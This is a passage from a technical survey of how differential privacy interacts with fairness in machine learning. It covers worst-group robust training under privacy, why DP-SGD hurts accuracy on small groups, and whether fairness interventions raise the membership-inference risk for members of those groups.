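The lower bound assumes that the data are already collected. A developer who can still request records from any group can draw more from those that do badly. Zhou and Bassily's adaptive method picks a group at random in each round, using the adversary's current weights as probabilities, and draws two new records from it. One updates the model through a private online learning algorithm, which learns from records as they arrive. The method adds noise to the model's loss on the other and uses the result to update the adversary's weights. The excess risk is at most about

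√(√d/(εK)) + √(p/(Kε²)).

In the example with 20 groups, this is worse than the phased algorithm, at 0.014 against 0.0065 for ε = 1 and 0.076 against 0.024 for ε = 0.1. It does so badly at small ε because the adversary learns from the loss on one record at a time, and hiding a single loss takes much more noise than hiding one record's effect on an average of thousands.

The adaptive method does better when there are many groups. For ε near 1, its rate is better when the number of groups, p, is at least as large as both √d and K/d, or lies between √(K/√d) and √d. With a million records (K) and 10,000 parameters (d), that means 100 groups or more. At 1,000 groups, the phased algorithm's error is about 0.13 and the adaptive method's is about 0.04. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because that bound applies to a learner limited to 1,000 records from the worst group, and the adaptive method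 can draw many more. Zhou and Bassily leave open the best possible rate when the learner can choose where to sample.

### Unequal and overlapping groups

Real groups are rarely equal in size, although the analysis of fixed datasets assumes they are. The lower-bound argument still works if the group with the added constant is the smallest one. If that group has m records, the error on the hardest data is at least about 1/√m + √d/(εm), however many records the other groups have. The size of the smallest group therefore matters more than the number of groups. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, the privacy term √d/(εm) is 0.02 for a group of 5,000 and 0.2 for a group of 500. At ε = 0.1, the term for the group of 500 rises to 2. Since losses lie between 0 and 1, no method with that level of privacy can guarantee much for that group in the worst case.

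Zhou and Bassily's algorithm for fixed datasets shows where the loss in accuracy comes from. At each step it picks a group according to the adversary's weights, takes a noisy gradient step on a batch from that group, then updates the weights using noisy group losses. Ordinary DP-SGD would lose its privacy guarantee if a developer oversampled one group in this way. This algorithm keeps its guarantee by adding enough noise to cover the case where it picks the same group at every step. The gradient noise therefore has to be p times as large as for training on all K records equally, and it affects predictions for every group.

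People can belong to several groups at once, for example by age, sex and region, but the privacy proofs count each record as part of only one group's data. If a record belongs to five groups, replacing it can change five group averages, so the fixed-data algorithm needs up to five times the noise on its group losses. Its gradient noise can stay the same, because it already covers a record whose group comes up at every step. In the phased algorithm, a record that appears in five groups' data in the same round can move the solution up to five times as far, so the noise on the parameters has to grow to match. However, groups can also be larger when they overlap. Two sexes, five age bands and thirteen regions make 20 groups, and most of them could contain well over a twentieth of the records, which would be the average share without overlap.

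The guarantee for fixed groups compares datasets in which one record has different contents but stays in the same group, so it doesn't directly hide which group a person belongs to. A developer who uses ethnicity or a diagnosis as the group label needs a guarantee that also covers moving a record between groups.

### Can a private model have equal error rates?

Some fairness rules require equal error rates across groups instead of a low worst-group loss, and strict versions can be impossible to satisfy under differential privacy (DP). *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) reports cases in which DP rules out exactly equal false-positive and false-negative rates, even for a learner that knows the whole data distribution. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal identifies a gap in their proof: the classifier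 it treats as unfair on a constructed population actually has equal true-positive rates there. Agarwal then proves a stronger result by a different route.

The proof applies to pure DP, where δ = 0. If a learner has any chance of producing a given classifier from one dataset, it must have some chance of producing it from every dataset. Otherwise, somewhere along a chain of neighbouring datasets, the probability would fall from a positive number to zero, which pure DP forbids because e^ε times zero is still zero. So if every classifier the learner produces is guaranteed to be fair on the learner's input data, each one must be fair on every possible population.

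Only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer can meet that condition. Suppose a lender's classifier refuses some type of applicant from group A and accepts some type from group B. A population could consist of just these two types, with nearly all the A applicants able to repay and nearly all the B applicants bound to default. The classifier would then refuse every A applicant who would repay and accept every B applicant who would repay. That is the largest possible gap in error rates, so allowing the rates to differ a little doesn't help.

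The argument depends on requiring that an unfair classifier never appear, not on how much noise privacy requires, since it works for any finite ε, even one too large to protect anyone. Cummings and colleagues show that a private learner can be accurate and approximately fair with high probability, and give an efficient algorithm. Allowing a small chance of failure is enough to avoid the impossibility because pure DP only requires the probability of an unfair classifier to be above zero. At ε = 1, if two datasets differ in 100 records, an output that is certain on one can have a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ on the other. A δ above zero, as in DP-SGD, also breaks the first step of the proof, since an output with probability below δ may have probability zero on a neighbouring dataset.

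*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, even without privacy, requiring exactly equal true-positive rates across groups is enough to rule out any classifier better than a constant one for some data distributions. Worst-group risk avoids this problem because it doesn't require equality, and a little noise raises it only slightly.

For developers who want similar error rates across groups, *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018) gives two private algorithms. One adjusts a trained classifier's decisions using each person's group, and the other builds fairness into training and needs no group labels at prediction time. The trade-off between fairness, accuracy and privacy can be milder when the classifier is allowed to use group membership, although treating people differently by group may be objectionable.

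### Private robustness without group labels

Laws may restrict collecting attributes such as race, in which case the developer has no labels with which to form groups. Xu and colleagues study private training for divergence-based DRO with a penalty of λ times the divergence. Handling a separate weight for each of the n records at every step would be slow, so they use a dual form that replaces them with one number η:

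min over θ and η of { η + (λ/n) · Σ ψ*((ℓᵢ − η)/λ) }, where ψ*(t) = max over a of (ta − ψ(a)).

This looks like the variational formula for CVaR, with a smooth curve in place of the excess loss over η. For the KL divergence, the best η has an exact formula, and the objective becomes

λ · log((1/n) · Σ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)).

DP Double-SPIDER and DP Recursive-SPIDER both need less noise because they track changes in the gradient. They periodically estimate the whole gradient from a large batch and add noise to it. In between, they estimate only how much the gradient has changed since the last step. When the parameters have barely moved, one record can barely affect that change, so hiding its effect takes little noise. DP Double-SPIDER tracks the gradients for θ and η separately and works for a range of divergences. DP Recursive-SPIDER is for the KL divergence, where η drops out and the gradient is a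 ratio of two averages. It tracks each average privately.

For non-convex losses like those of neural networks, the theorems bound the length of the objective's gradient instead of the excess risk. For both algorithms, the bound is about

(√d/(nε))^(2/3),

which matches the best known result for ordinary private training with non-convex losses. A short gradient means that small changes to the parameters would barely improve the objective, but the model may still be poor. The formula also contains no counterpart of τ or p, which makes robustness look free. The extra cost is in the constants, which depend on λ. With a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one record can multiply its term exp(ℓᵢ/λ) by as much as e^(1/λ). That is about 55 at λ = 0.25 but astronomically large at 0.001, the lower limit that Xu and colleagues set for λ in their experiments.

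They tested the algorithms on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images in each of five classes and only 100 in each of the other five. At ε = 0.5, the new algorithms reached 56% and 54% test accuracy, compared with 42% and 43% for two earlier private methods and 68% for a non-private one. The gains on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA were only about one to four percentage points.

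These are overall accuracies, which don't show how the worst class did. Because the test set is balanced, a model that correctly classifies 90% of the examples from common classes and 20% of those from rare ones has the same 55% accuracy as a model that gets 55% right in every class. Only the second model would succeed on a tail objective.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy came from private training. According to the appendix, the main experiments started from a network that already had about 55.5% accuracy after 12 passes through the data, and both algorithms finished within two points of that at every ε. In a separate test that started from a network with 46% accuracy, DP Double-SPIDER stayed at about 46%, while the earlier methods fell to between 22% and 31%. The new algorithms seem to damage a pretrained network less, but this doesn't show that they learn more under privacy.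 The theorems also assume that the privacy guarantee covers any private data used to produce the starting point, but Xu and colleagues describe no privacy protection for the pretraining.

### An attack that succeeds too often

Xu and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack based on the model's confidence. Its AUC was 0.97 against DP Double-SPIDER at every ε from 0.1 to 10, and between 0.78 and 0.82 against DP Recursive-SPIDER. They take the difference as evidence that DP Recursive-SPIDER protects privacy better. But at ε = 0.1 the guarantee allows an AUC of at most 0.525 for either algorithm, so the guarantee or the test must be flawed.

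One possible cause is a mismatch between the training and test sets. Common classes make up 98% of the training images but only half of the test images. If the non-members came from the test set, an attacker could guess "member" for every image from a common class and reach an AUC of 0.74 without learning anything about membership. The ceiling of 0.525 applies only when members and non-members come from the same population, so 0.74 would not violate DP.

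The mismatch can't fully explain the measured AUCs, though. In half of all member and non-member pairs, one image is from a common class and the other from a rare class, and the attacker might rank all of those pairs correctly. In the other half, both images are from the same kind of class, so the limit of 0.525 still applies if the images are otherwise comparable. The highest possible AUC at ε = 0.1 is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.525, or about 0.76. Even the 0.82 measured for DP Recursive-SPIDER is above that.

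Pretraining on the private images without noise could explain the rest. The stated ε would then not cover the final model, and the leakage would hardly depend on ε, which matches the results. This explanation is plausible for DP Recursive-SPIDER but less convincing for DP Double-SPIDER, where an AUC of 0.97 would require an AUC of at least 0.94 between images of the same kind. A simple attack on ordinary CIFAR-10 models is right only about 60% of the time, so a further mistake in the training code or the attack is also possible. None of this disproves the theorems, but the experiments can't show that the trained models had the privacy their ε implies.

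### Robustness to bad data instead of a bad tail

Some forms of robustness need no extra weight on rare records. Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, train fault detectors for industrial machines by federated learning, in which each site keeps its own records and sends only model updates to a central server. To protect against faulty sensors and labelling mistakes, they assume an adversary who can shift a record's measurements or change its label, with the total change limited by Wasserstein distance. The amount of noise each site must add to its model update doesn't depend on how much the adversary may change the data, whereas with CVaR a smaller τ requires more noise.

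Sites with fewer records must add more noise. All else being equal, a site with 100 records must add ten times as much as a site with 1,000. Tests used five small public datasets, with four sites holding a few dozen records each and a total ε of about 3.7. The robust method scored highest of three private methods on three datasets, second on one and last on one. Some leads were tiny, such as 0.564 against 0.559 on the iris flower dataset, where scores typically varied by about 0.07 between runs. On the skin disease dataset, the robust method scored 0.51 with privacy and 0.92 without.

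## What happens to small groups when a network is trained privately?

Private training may have lowered the score on the skin disease data more for some diseases than for others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared neural networks trained with and without DP-SGD and found that groups with few training records usually lost the most accuracy. Much of this loss comes from how DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, not from the definition of differential privacy. Later studies found that the data, the metric and the tuning also affect the size of the loss and sometimes which group loses more.

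### A digit with 500 images

For a controlled test, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used MNIST's handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and kept about 6,000 of each other digit, so a random batch of 256 contained two or three 8s. The network had 431,000 parameters. With a clipping bound C of 1 and a noise multiplier z of 0.8, 60 passes through the data gave ε = 6.23.

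Without clipping or noise, the network got 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s right. Either clipping or noise alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%. With both, accuracy on 8s fell to 77%, while accuracy on 2s was 98%. If the test cases had the same mix of digits as the training data, this 20-point drop would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.2 points, even though the error on the worst-off group, the 8s, rose from 3% to 23%.

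Clipping and noise each cause a 4-point loss on their own. Together they cause a 20-point loss, rather than the 8 points they would if their effects added up, because clipping removes what would otherwise protect a rare group from the noise.

In ordinary training, a network at first fits a rare group badly, so the group's gradients are long. Early in the run without clipping or noise, the average gradient for 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. The long gradients moved the parameters until the network fitted the 8s too, and after 10 passes all the lengths were below 1. In the private run, the average gradient for 8s reached 170 and was still 110 at the end, when the average for common digits was 11. Without clipping, an 8 would then have had about ten times the influence of an image of a common digit, which nearly makes up for 8s being 12 times rarer. Clipping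 removes this compensation by cutting both gradients to a length of 1.

The noise is the same whichever digits are in the batch. It has a standard deviation of 0.8 in each of 431,000 coordinates, for a total length of about 525. After clipping, the 2s in an average batch can add at most 28 to the sum of gradients, and the 8s at most 2.3. Much of the noise cancels out over thousands of steps, so a small but steady contribution can still have an effect. But when noise moves the network away from a good solution for 8s, their clipped gradients can't grow to bring it back. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that noise without clipping did little damage because the gradients were large enough to compensate.

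Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, put the two effects into one formula. They consider a single step with Laplace noise, in which the batch contains b_k records from group k. The expected error in the group's average gradient is at most

C/(ε · b_k) + the group's average of max(0, |gᵢ| − C).

The first term is the noise divided among the group's records. It is about 12 times as large for the 8s as for the 2s. The second term is the part of the gradients that clipping removes. A higher C reduces the second term but increases the first.

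Changing the training settings did not close the gap in the digit experiment. The gap was at least 20 points at every ε that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried, compared with less than 3 points without privacy. Larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε. Longer training also used more of the privacy budget and did not eliminate the gap. With 50 images of the digit, the private network could not learn it at all.

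### Faces, tweets and species

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar patterns in more realistic tasks:

- **Faces.** They trained a network to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. Private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. However, the two groups came from different photo collections, and a test set of 5,000 with the same split has only about 83 darker-skinned faces. In a second task, predicting age from 60,000 faces, the private network tended to be less accurate on smaller groups, and those with low accuracy to begin with lost the most.
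- **Tweets.** The training set had 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and the task was to tell positive from negative ones. At ε = 3.87 and ε = 8.99, accuracy stayed almost perfect on the first group and fell much further on the second than it did without privacy. To make training feasible, they had added an emoji to 90% of the tweets that gave away the answer, with different emojis for each group. The result therefore says more about learning a rare cue than about understanding a dialect.
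- **Species.** In a set of 60,000 nature photographs, the largest class was birds, with 20,574 images, and the smallest was ray-finned fish, with 1,119. At ε = 4.67, the private network nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes but did much worse on small ones. Reptiles were an exception, with few images but good accuracy either way.

A language model trained privately on posts by 80,000 Reddit users mostly predicted very common words. It did worse than one trained without privacy protection for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, and better for those with extremely small vocabularies.

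### Is group size the real cause?

The reptiles suggest that size isn't everything. Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, looked for the other causes by calculating how much one step of DP-SGD raises a group's loss compared with an ordinary step. For a group a and a learning rate r, the increase is approximately the sum of two terms:

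- clipping: r · ⟨g_a, g − ḡ⟩, plus a correction that is usually small;
- noise: ½ · r² · s² · tr(H_a).

Here g_a is the group's average gradient, g is the average gradient over all the data, and ḡ is that average after clipping. The angle brackets denote the dot product. The clipping term measures how much progress the group loses when clipping changes the overall step. In the noise term, s is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient, and tr(H_a) is the curvature of the group's loss, summed over all parameters.

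Curvature matters because the effects of random steps in opposite directions cancel out on a straight slope but not on a curved one. Suppose one group's loss is 5x² and another's is 0.5x². Moving x randomly by 0.1 in either direction from 0, the best value for both groups, adds 0.05 to the first group's loss and 0.005 to the second's.

Tran and colleagues show that, for a simple linear classifier, gradients are longer and curvature is higher when the input values are larger. Curvature is also higher for cases near the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure. With two classes and inputs of the same size, it is about 25 times as high for a case with probabilities of 50% and 50% as for one with 99% and 1%. A large group can therefore suffer more than a small one if its members have more extreme values or are harder to classify. Tran and colleagues report that group size was not a major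 factor in their experiments.

Their theorem about clipping is weaker evidence for this than the experiments. It guarantees that group a loses more from clipping than group b if

‖g_a‖ · (p_a − p_a²/2) ≥ 5C/2 + ‖g_b‖ · (1 + p_b + p_b²/2),

where p is each group's share of the data. The 8s made up 0.9% of the digit data. To meet the condition at C = 1, their average gradient would need a length of more than 270 even if the gradients of all other digits were zero. The highest value in the private run was 170. Even a case with a clear 20-point loss therefore fails the test, so failing it doesn't show that a small group is safe. The theorem also assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

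### Shorter steps or wrong turns

Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that the length of the gradients is only part of the explanation, because clipping records separately can also change the direction of the combined step. Suppose nine common records each have the gradient (1, 0) and a rare one has (0, 9). The sum is (9, 9), which is equally good for both kinds. With C = 1, clipping changes the sum to (9, 1), which is about 6 degrees from the direction that suits the common records. A higher learning rate can lengthen this step but can't correct its direction.

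Esipova and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training two networks on digits without adding noise, with 8s again making up about 1% of the data. One network took steps of the clipped length in the original direction, and got 93.5% of 8s and 99.0% of 2s right. The other took steps of the original length in the clipped direction, and got 84.1% of 8s and 96.8% of 2s right. The change in direction lowered accuracy more than the change in length did, especially on the rare 8s. They therefore propose scaling all gradients by the same factor, which is one of several modified forms of clipping.

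They also found a tighter condition for when clipping harms one group more than another, based on angles instead of lengths. On Adult, a set of US census records used to predict income, this condition closely tracked the harm from changes in direction. The corresponding limit from Tran and colleagues did not show which group clipping was hurting more.

Esipova and colleagues argue that the change in direction is the most significant source of unfairness, because noise tends to cancel out while errors in direction accumulate. The experiment doesn't settle this, because neither network was trained with noise. One of them also took full-length steps in the wrong direction, whereas DP-SGD takes shorter ones. In the original digit experiment, clipping without noise changed both direction and length but produced only 4 points of the 20-point loss. Misdirected steps matter, but most of that loss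 appeared only when noise was added.

### A bound for a small network

Unlike the theorem about clipping, a newer result doesn't need a convex loss. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a small convolutional network with two classes. Each input has one patch with a feature that identifies its class and one patch of random background. Most members of a class share a common feature and the others have a rare one, which defines a majority and a minority group within each class. After T steps of DP-SGD, a group's expected loss on new cases is, with high probability, at most

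e^(−c₁Λγu²T/m) · L₀ + c₂/(γΛ√n) + c₃ms/(γΛu).

The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ are unspecified. L₀ is the loss before training, n is the number of records, m is the number of neurons for each class, and s is again the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient. Three quantities depend on the group:

- γ is its share of the training data;
- u is the strength of its feature;
- Λ = C/(u + w√d) is its clipping factor, where w is the strength of the background and d is the number of values in a patch. A smaller Λ means heavier clipping.

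The first term is what the network has not yet learned. It shrinks with every step, but more slowly for a group that is small, has a weak feature or loses more of its gradient to clipping. The second term is sampling error, which falls as n grows.

The third term is the error from privacy noise. DP-SGD sets the noise in proportion to the clipping bound, so s = zC/B for batches of B records. Substituting this and the definition of Λ gives

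c₃ · (mz/(γB)) · (1 + w√d/u).

γB is the average number of the group's records in a batch, which was 2.3 for the 8s. Halving that number doubles the error from noise. C has cancelled out, so a lower clipping bound doesn't increase this term, though it does slow learning and increase sampling error. Longer training doesn't fully solve the problem, because the noise needed for a fixed ε grows with √T. That fits what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov saw when they trained for longer.

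Xu and Chen tested the theory on synthetic data with four groups. The largest had 44% of the records and a feature strength of 4, and the smallest had 11% and a strength of 0.5. With their background noise, the third term is about 13 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. A factor of 4 comes from the smallest group's size and the rest from its weaker feature. In the experiment, groups with stronger features had lower losses, and the gaps widened as the noise increased. But the largest group also had the strongest feature and the smallest had the weakest, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from size and how much from feature strength.

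Xu and Chen also give a lower bound on the expected loss, because an upper bound alone can't prove that a small group does worse. The lower bound's privacy term also rises as a group's share or feature strength falls. But the lower bound doesn't contain the clipping factor, and it subtracts a term that can cancel the rest when the dataset is small. Both bounds assume that the features are perpendicular, that batches are a fixed fraction of the data, and that the loss on every case stays above some positive number.

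### When the larger group loses more

Xu, Du and Wu repeated the digit experiment and found an even larger disparity than the original. Private training lowered accuracy by 68 points on the rare 8s and by 7 points on the 2s. When they restored the missing 8s, the losses were 7 and 9 points respectively, so the shortage of images was responsible for the disparity. They then trained private logistic regression models on the Adult dataset and on Dutch census records, with men and women as the groups.

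| Dataset | Men | Women | Accuracy lost, men | Accuracy lost, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, original | 30,527 | 14,695 | 7.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Adult, equal groups | 14,000 | 14,000 | 5.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Dutch, original | 30,273 | 30,147 | 15.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Dutch, fewer women | 30,000 | 10,000 | 8.6 points | 24.0 points |

Men lost more in the first three cases, although they were never the smaller group. In the fourth case, removing two-thirds of the women raised women's loss from 4.7 to 24.0 points. So group size matters in tabular data too, but other differences between groups can outweigh it.

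On Adult, much of the difference between men and women may come from using accuracy as the metric. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, which about 31% of the men and 11% of the women do. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would be right for 69% of men and 89% of women. The private model trained on the original data was right for 69% and 88%, so it had apparently learned little beyond the most common answer. Women lost less accuracy because that answer is correct for more of them, not because the model worked better for them. The few women with high incomes would have lost the most, but the average accuracy for women doesn't show this.

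Datasets also differ in how much a model can learn about one group from examples of another. A network can learn which shapes to label "8" only from images of 8s. In census data, the link between education and income is partly the same for men and women, so a model can use data on either group to learn about the other.

In most of these cases, the group that lost more accuracy had longer gradients during private training, which Xu, Du and Wu consider the direct cause of the greater loss. But a model that fits a group badly will also have long gradients on that group's records, so the correlation alone can't establish whether the long gradients caused the poor fit or resulted from it.

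### How much depends on metrics and tuning?

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, measured the effect in several ways on six datasets at ε = 5. They first trained private networks with the settings that worked best without privacy, choosing only the clipping bound separately. Private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on Adult, CelebA, MNIST and a set of re-arrest records, but not on bar exam results or employment records.

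Whether private training widens the gap between groups depends on the metric. On the employment records, where the groups were people with and without difficulty seeing, the gaps in error rates and AUC grew but the accuracy gap didn't. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. On Adult, the AUC gap didn't grow. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a model's scores fall below the threshold for a "yes" but stay in the same order, accuracy can drop while AUC stays the same.

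Tuning explains an even larger disagreement. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private network got 77% of the rare 8s right, but when Xu, Du and Wu repeated the experiment, their network got only 25% right. Both used the same clipping bound, noise multiplier, batch size and number of passes. The main difference in the reported settings is the learning rate, which was 0.05 for the first network and 0.01 for the second.

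When nearly every gradient is longer than C, raising C fivefold makes both the clipped gradients and the noise five times as large, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate fivefold. Xu, Du and Wu raised C fivefold, to 5, without changing ε. The drop in accuracy on 8s shrank from 68 points to 11, leaving accuracy at 82%, and the drop on 2s shrank from 7 points to 1.5. Most of the 68-point drop therefore occurred because the network had learned too slowly. Poor tuning reduces accuracy most on rare classes because the network learns them last. Even with the larger C, the 8s lost about seven times as much accuracy as the 2s.

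According to Demelius and colleagues, a 2023 study by de Oliveira and others suggested that private training need not increase unfairness if developers tune the private model itself. Demelius and colleagues tested this with up to 384 combinations of settings per dataset. Tuning for accuracy raised the private model's overall accuracy on all six datasets. It narrowed the accuracy gap on three tabular datasets, but removed the effect of privacy on that gap only for the re-arrest records. It did not significantly narrow the gap on either image dataset, CelebA or MNIST. Accurate private models tended to have similar gaps, so also selecting for fairness among them would probably make little difference.

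These experiments also leave the privacy loss from tuning out of ε. Papernot and Steinke (2021) show in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that choosing settings from non-private training runs can leak information about the data. They also prove that the extra leakage is modest under certain assumptions if every run is private.

### Can more data remove the effect?

For some simple models, it can. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove a limit on how much privacy can change several measures of fairness, including the difference between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy. For a model with d parameters, the change is at most proportional to

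χ · √d/(nε).

The proof starts with how far privacy noise moves the model's parameters. A case's margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. A small change in the parameters changes margins only slightly, so predictions can flip only where the margin was already close to zero. The factor χ is larger when many cases in the group, or in the whole population, have small margins.

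Mangold and colleagues calculated the most that privacy could change the accuracy difference for logistic regression at ε = 1. The limit was 9.8 points with about 182,000 CelebA records, described by attributes instead of pixels, and 0.26 points with 1.5 million census records. The changes they observed were smaller than these limits.

The n in the formula is the size of the whole dataset, so a small group benefits from everyone's records as long as its margins aren't too small. This is consistent with Sanyal and colleagues' finding that privacy can harm rare subpopulations however large the dataset is, because in their model a learner has to memorize each subpopulation separately. A logistic regression with 39 attributes can't memorize thousands of separate cases even without privacy, so it loses less when trained privately.

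The limit is also relative to the best non-private model of the same type, which may itself serve a small group badly. It requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Extending the limit to neural networks would take a bound on how far private training moves their parameters, which Mangold and colleagues describe as a challenging problem.

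## Does protecting the worst-off group expose its members?

A developer who finds that a model does badly on a small group can retrain it with a fairness constraint or a worst-group objective. Developers usually do this without DP, so nothing limits how much the model depends on any one record. The retrained model may learn a general rule that works for the group, or it may memorize the group's few training records, which makes those people easier to detect. In *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Strobel and Shokri (2022) saw strong evidence that group fairness and individual privacy are incompatible. Part of that evidence was an impossibility result by Cummings and colleagues, which applies only if a learner must never produce an unfair classifier. The experimental evidence is now more mixed.

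### How equal error rates can lead to memorization

Training can equalize error rates only on the training data. Suppose a model gets 90% of the training records right in a large group and 50% in a small one. The model can close this gap by learning a better rule for the small group, memorizing that group's records, or doing worse on the large group.

Of these, memorization is what helps an attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model gives the correct label. If the model's accuracy on the small group is a for training records and b for new cases, and half the people tested are members, the attack is right with probability

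½ + (a − b)/2.

With a at 50% and b at 45%, the attack is right 52.5% of the time. A better rule might raise the two accuracies to 90% and 85%, which would leave the attack's success rate unchanged. But if memorization raises a to 90% and leaves b at 45%, the attack is right 72.5% of the time. Attacks that also use the model's confidence can do better, so the formula gives a minimum for the success rate of the best attack.

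People in small groups are more exposed to begin with. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* derives this for a simplified setting in which each group depends mainly on its own parameters. If a group has m training records, leaving one out changes the model's score for that record by an amount proportional to 1/m. Other things being equal, someone in a group of 20 affects their own score 50 times as much as someone in a group of 1,000.

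### Fairness constraints on decision trees

In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) tested equalized odds, a constraint that limits how much false-positive and false-negative rates can differ between groups. They enforced it with the reductions approach, which repeatedly retrains a model with higher penalties for the errors that break the constraint. The final classifier picks at random among the resulting models.

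The attack classifies a record as a member when its loss is below a threshold, with a separate threshold for each subgroup (a combination of protected group and true label). The thresholds are the ones that worked best on the actual members and non-members, so the results describe a well-informed attacker.

The first experiment used 2,500 synthetic records, half of them for training. The smallest subgroup had only about 25 training records. For a small neural network, the constraint raised accuracy on that subgroup's training records from 48% to 81%, but accuracy on new cases from the subgroup rose only from 42% to 54%. The attack's accuracy on the subgroup rose from 61% to 68%, and on one especially vulnerable record it rose from 63% to 93%.

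They then trained decision trees on three real datasets. The effect was clearest on 16,672 law school records, with race as the protected attribute. The table shows the subgroup on which the unconstrained model was least accurate.

| Permitted gap | Accuracy, training records | Accuracy, new cases | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 43.4% | 10.8% | 71.1% |
| 0.1 | 49.7% | 10.9% | 77.7% |
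| 0.01 | 53.8% | 10.9% | 81% |
| 0.001 | 54.3% | 11.8% | 81.8% |

The worst-off subgroup consisted of students from the larger racial group who had the unfavourable outcome, and it made up 2.7% of the data. The constraint made these students much easier to detect and raised accuracy on new cases by only one point. The accuracy gap between the two racial groups narrowed on new cases from 18 points to 11.5, but mostly because accuracy fell in the group where it had been higher.

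The constraint may not have caused all of the increase in leakage. The constrained models fitted the whole training set better than the unconstrained ones, with 97.6% accuracy instead of 95.9% on the law data and 79% instead of 72% on COMPAS, a set of re-arrest records. A constraint alone shouldn't improve the overall fit, so the two kinds of model probably differed in some other way too. Comparing only constrained models avoids this problem. Among these, tightening the permitted gap from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the attack's accuracy by 4 points, less than half of the total increase.

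### Why fair image classifiers seemed safer

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, found the opposite for neural networks. In their main example, a network learned to recognize smiles in CelebA photographs, with nine training images from one gender for every one from the other. They made it fairer with a method based on mixup, which trains on blends of examples. This reduced the gap in error rates from 21.7 points to 5.6 and raised overall accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%. The accuracy of a standard membership attack fell from 59.8% to 53.2%.

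*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that fairness training made the network less confident about most of its training images, so members looked more like non-members. The paper also reports lower attack accuracy for other fairness methods, including reweighting.

But these figures are averages over images, 90% of which came from the majority group. Suppose the attack's accuracy fell from 60% to 52% for the majority and rose from 58% to 64% for the minority. The average would then fall from 59.8% to 53.2%, as Tian and colleagues measured, even though the minority had become more exposed. They didn't report leakage by group, so their results don't contradict those of Chang and Shokri. The attack was also weak, because a classifier with two possible answers gives only one independent number, and a single threshold on that number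 can't separate members from easy non-members.

### Comparing the fair model with the original

Tian and colleagues designed an attack that uses the outputs of both the fair model and the original, unconstrained one. Easy images tend to get confident answers from both models, so comparing the two helps to distinguish images that are merely easy from images used in training. The comparison also helps because fairness training lowered confidence for most majority-group training images and raised it for minority-group ones, while scores for images outside the training set showed no such pattern.

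Suppose the fair model is 85% confident about each of two majority-group photographs, while the original model was 99% confident about one and 86% confident about the other. The photograph that got 99% is more likely to have been in the training data, but someone who saw only the fair model's output couldn't tell the two apart.

Tian and colleagues made the comparison using both a standard attack and LiRA, which uses shadow models. The first figure in each cell is the standard attack's accuracy, and the second is the share of members that LiRA identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

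| Dataset | Original model only | Fair model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 59.8% / 0.6% | 53.2% / 0.2% | 60.6% / 1.2% |
| UTKFace | 58.5% / 0.9% | 52.6% / 0.7% | 60.2% / 1.7% |
| FairFace | 63.6% / 1.3% | 63.3% / 0.9% | 65.2% / 2.3% |

Comparing the last two columns exaggerates the danger of releasing a fair model, because an attacker who has both models could attack the original alone. Using the fair model as well raises the attack's accuracy by less than two points. It also roughly doubles the share of members that LiRA identifies, but that share remains below 3%.

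Comparing the original model's outputs with the fair model's reveals much more about group membership. On CelebA, an attacker could guess a person's gender with 56.5% accuracy from the original model's outputs, 47.5% from the fair model's and 75.2% from both. Using both helps because fairness training tends to move the two groups' scores in opposite directions. Someone who has the photograph can usually see the person's gender anyway, but a similar comparison on other data might reveal a trait that is less obvious.

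An attacker would have access to both models if a company released the original and corrected it later. Anyone who had recorded the original's answers could compare them with the new ones, and an attacker might report the bias to prompt the correction. A company can prevent this comparison by applying the fairness method before release and never giving access to the original.

DP-SGD at ε = 0.85 reduced the accuracy of the paired attack on CelebA from 60.6% to 53.4%. A developer who releases two private models has to add their ε values, because the attacker sees both models. If δ is ignored, attack accuracy can be at most 70% against one model at ε = 0.85 and at most 85% against two.

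### What happens to each subgroup?

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* measured leakage separately for each subgroup, using LiRA and two threshold attacks. It tested five fairness methods on ten versions of six tabular datasets, plus one synthetic dataset.

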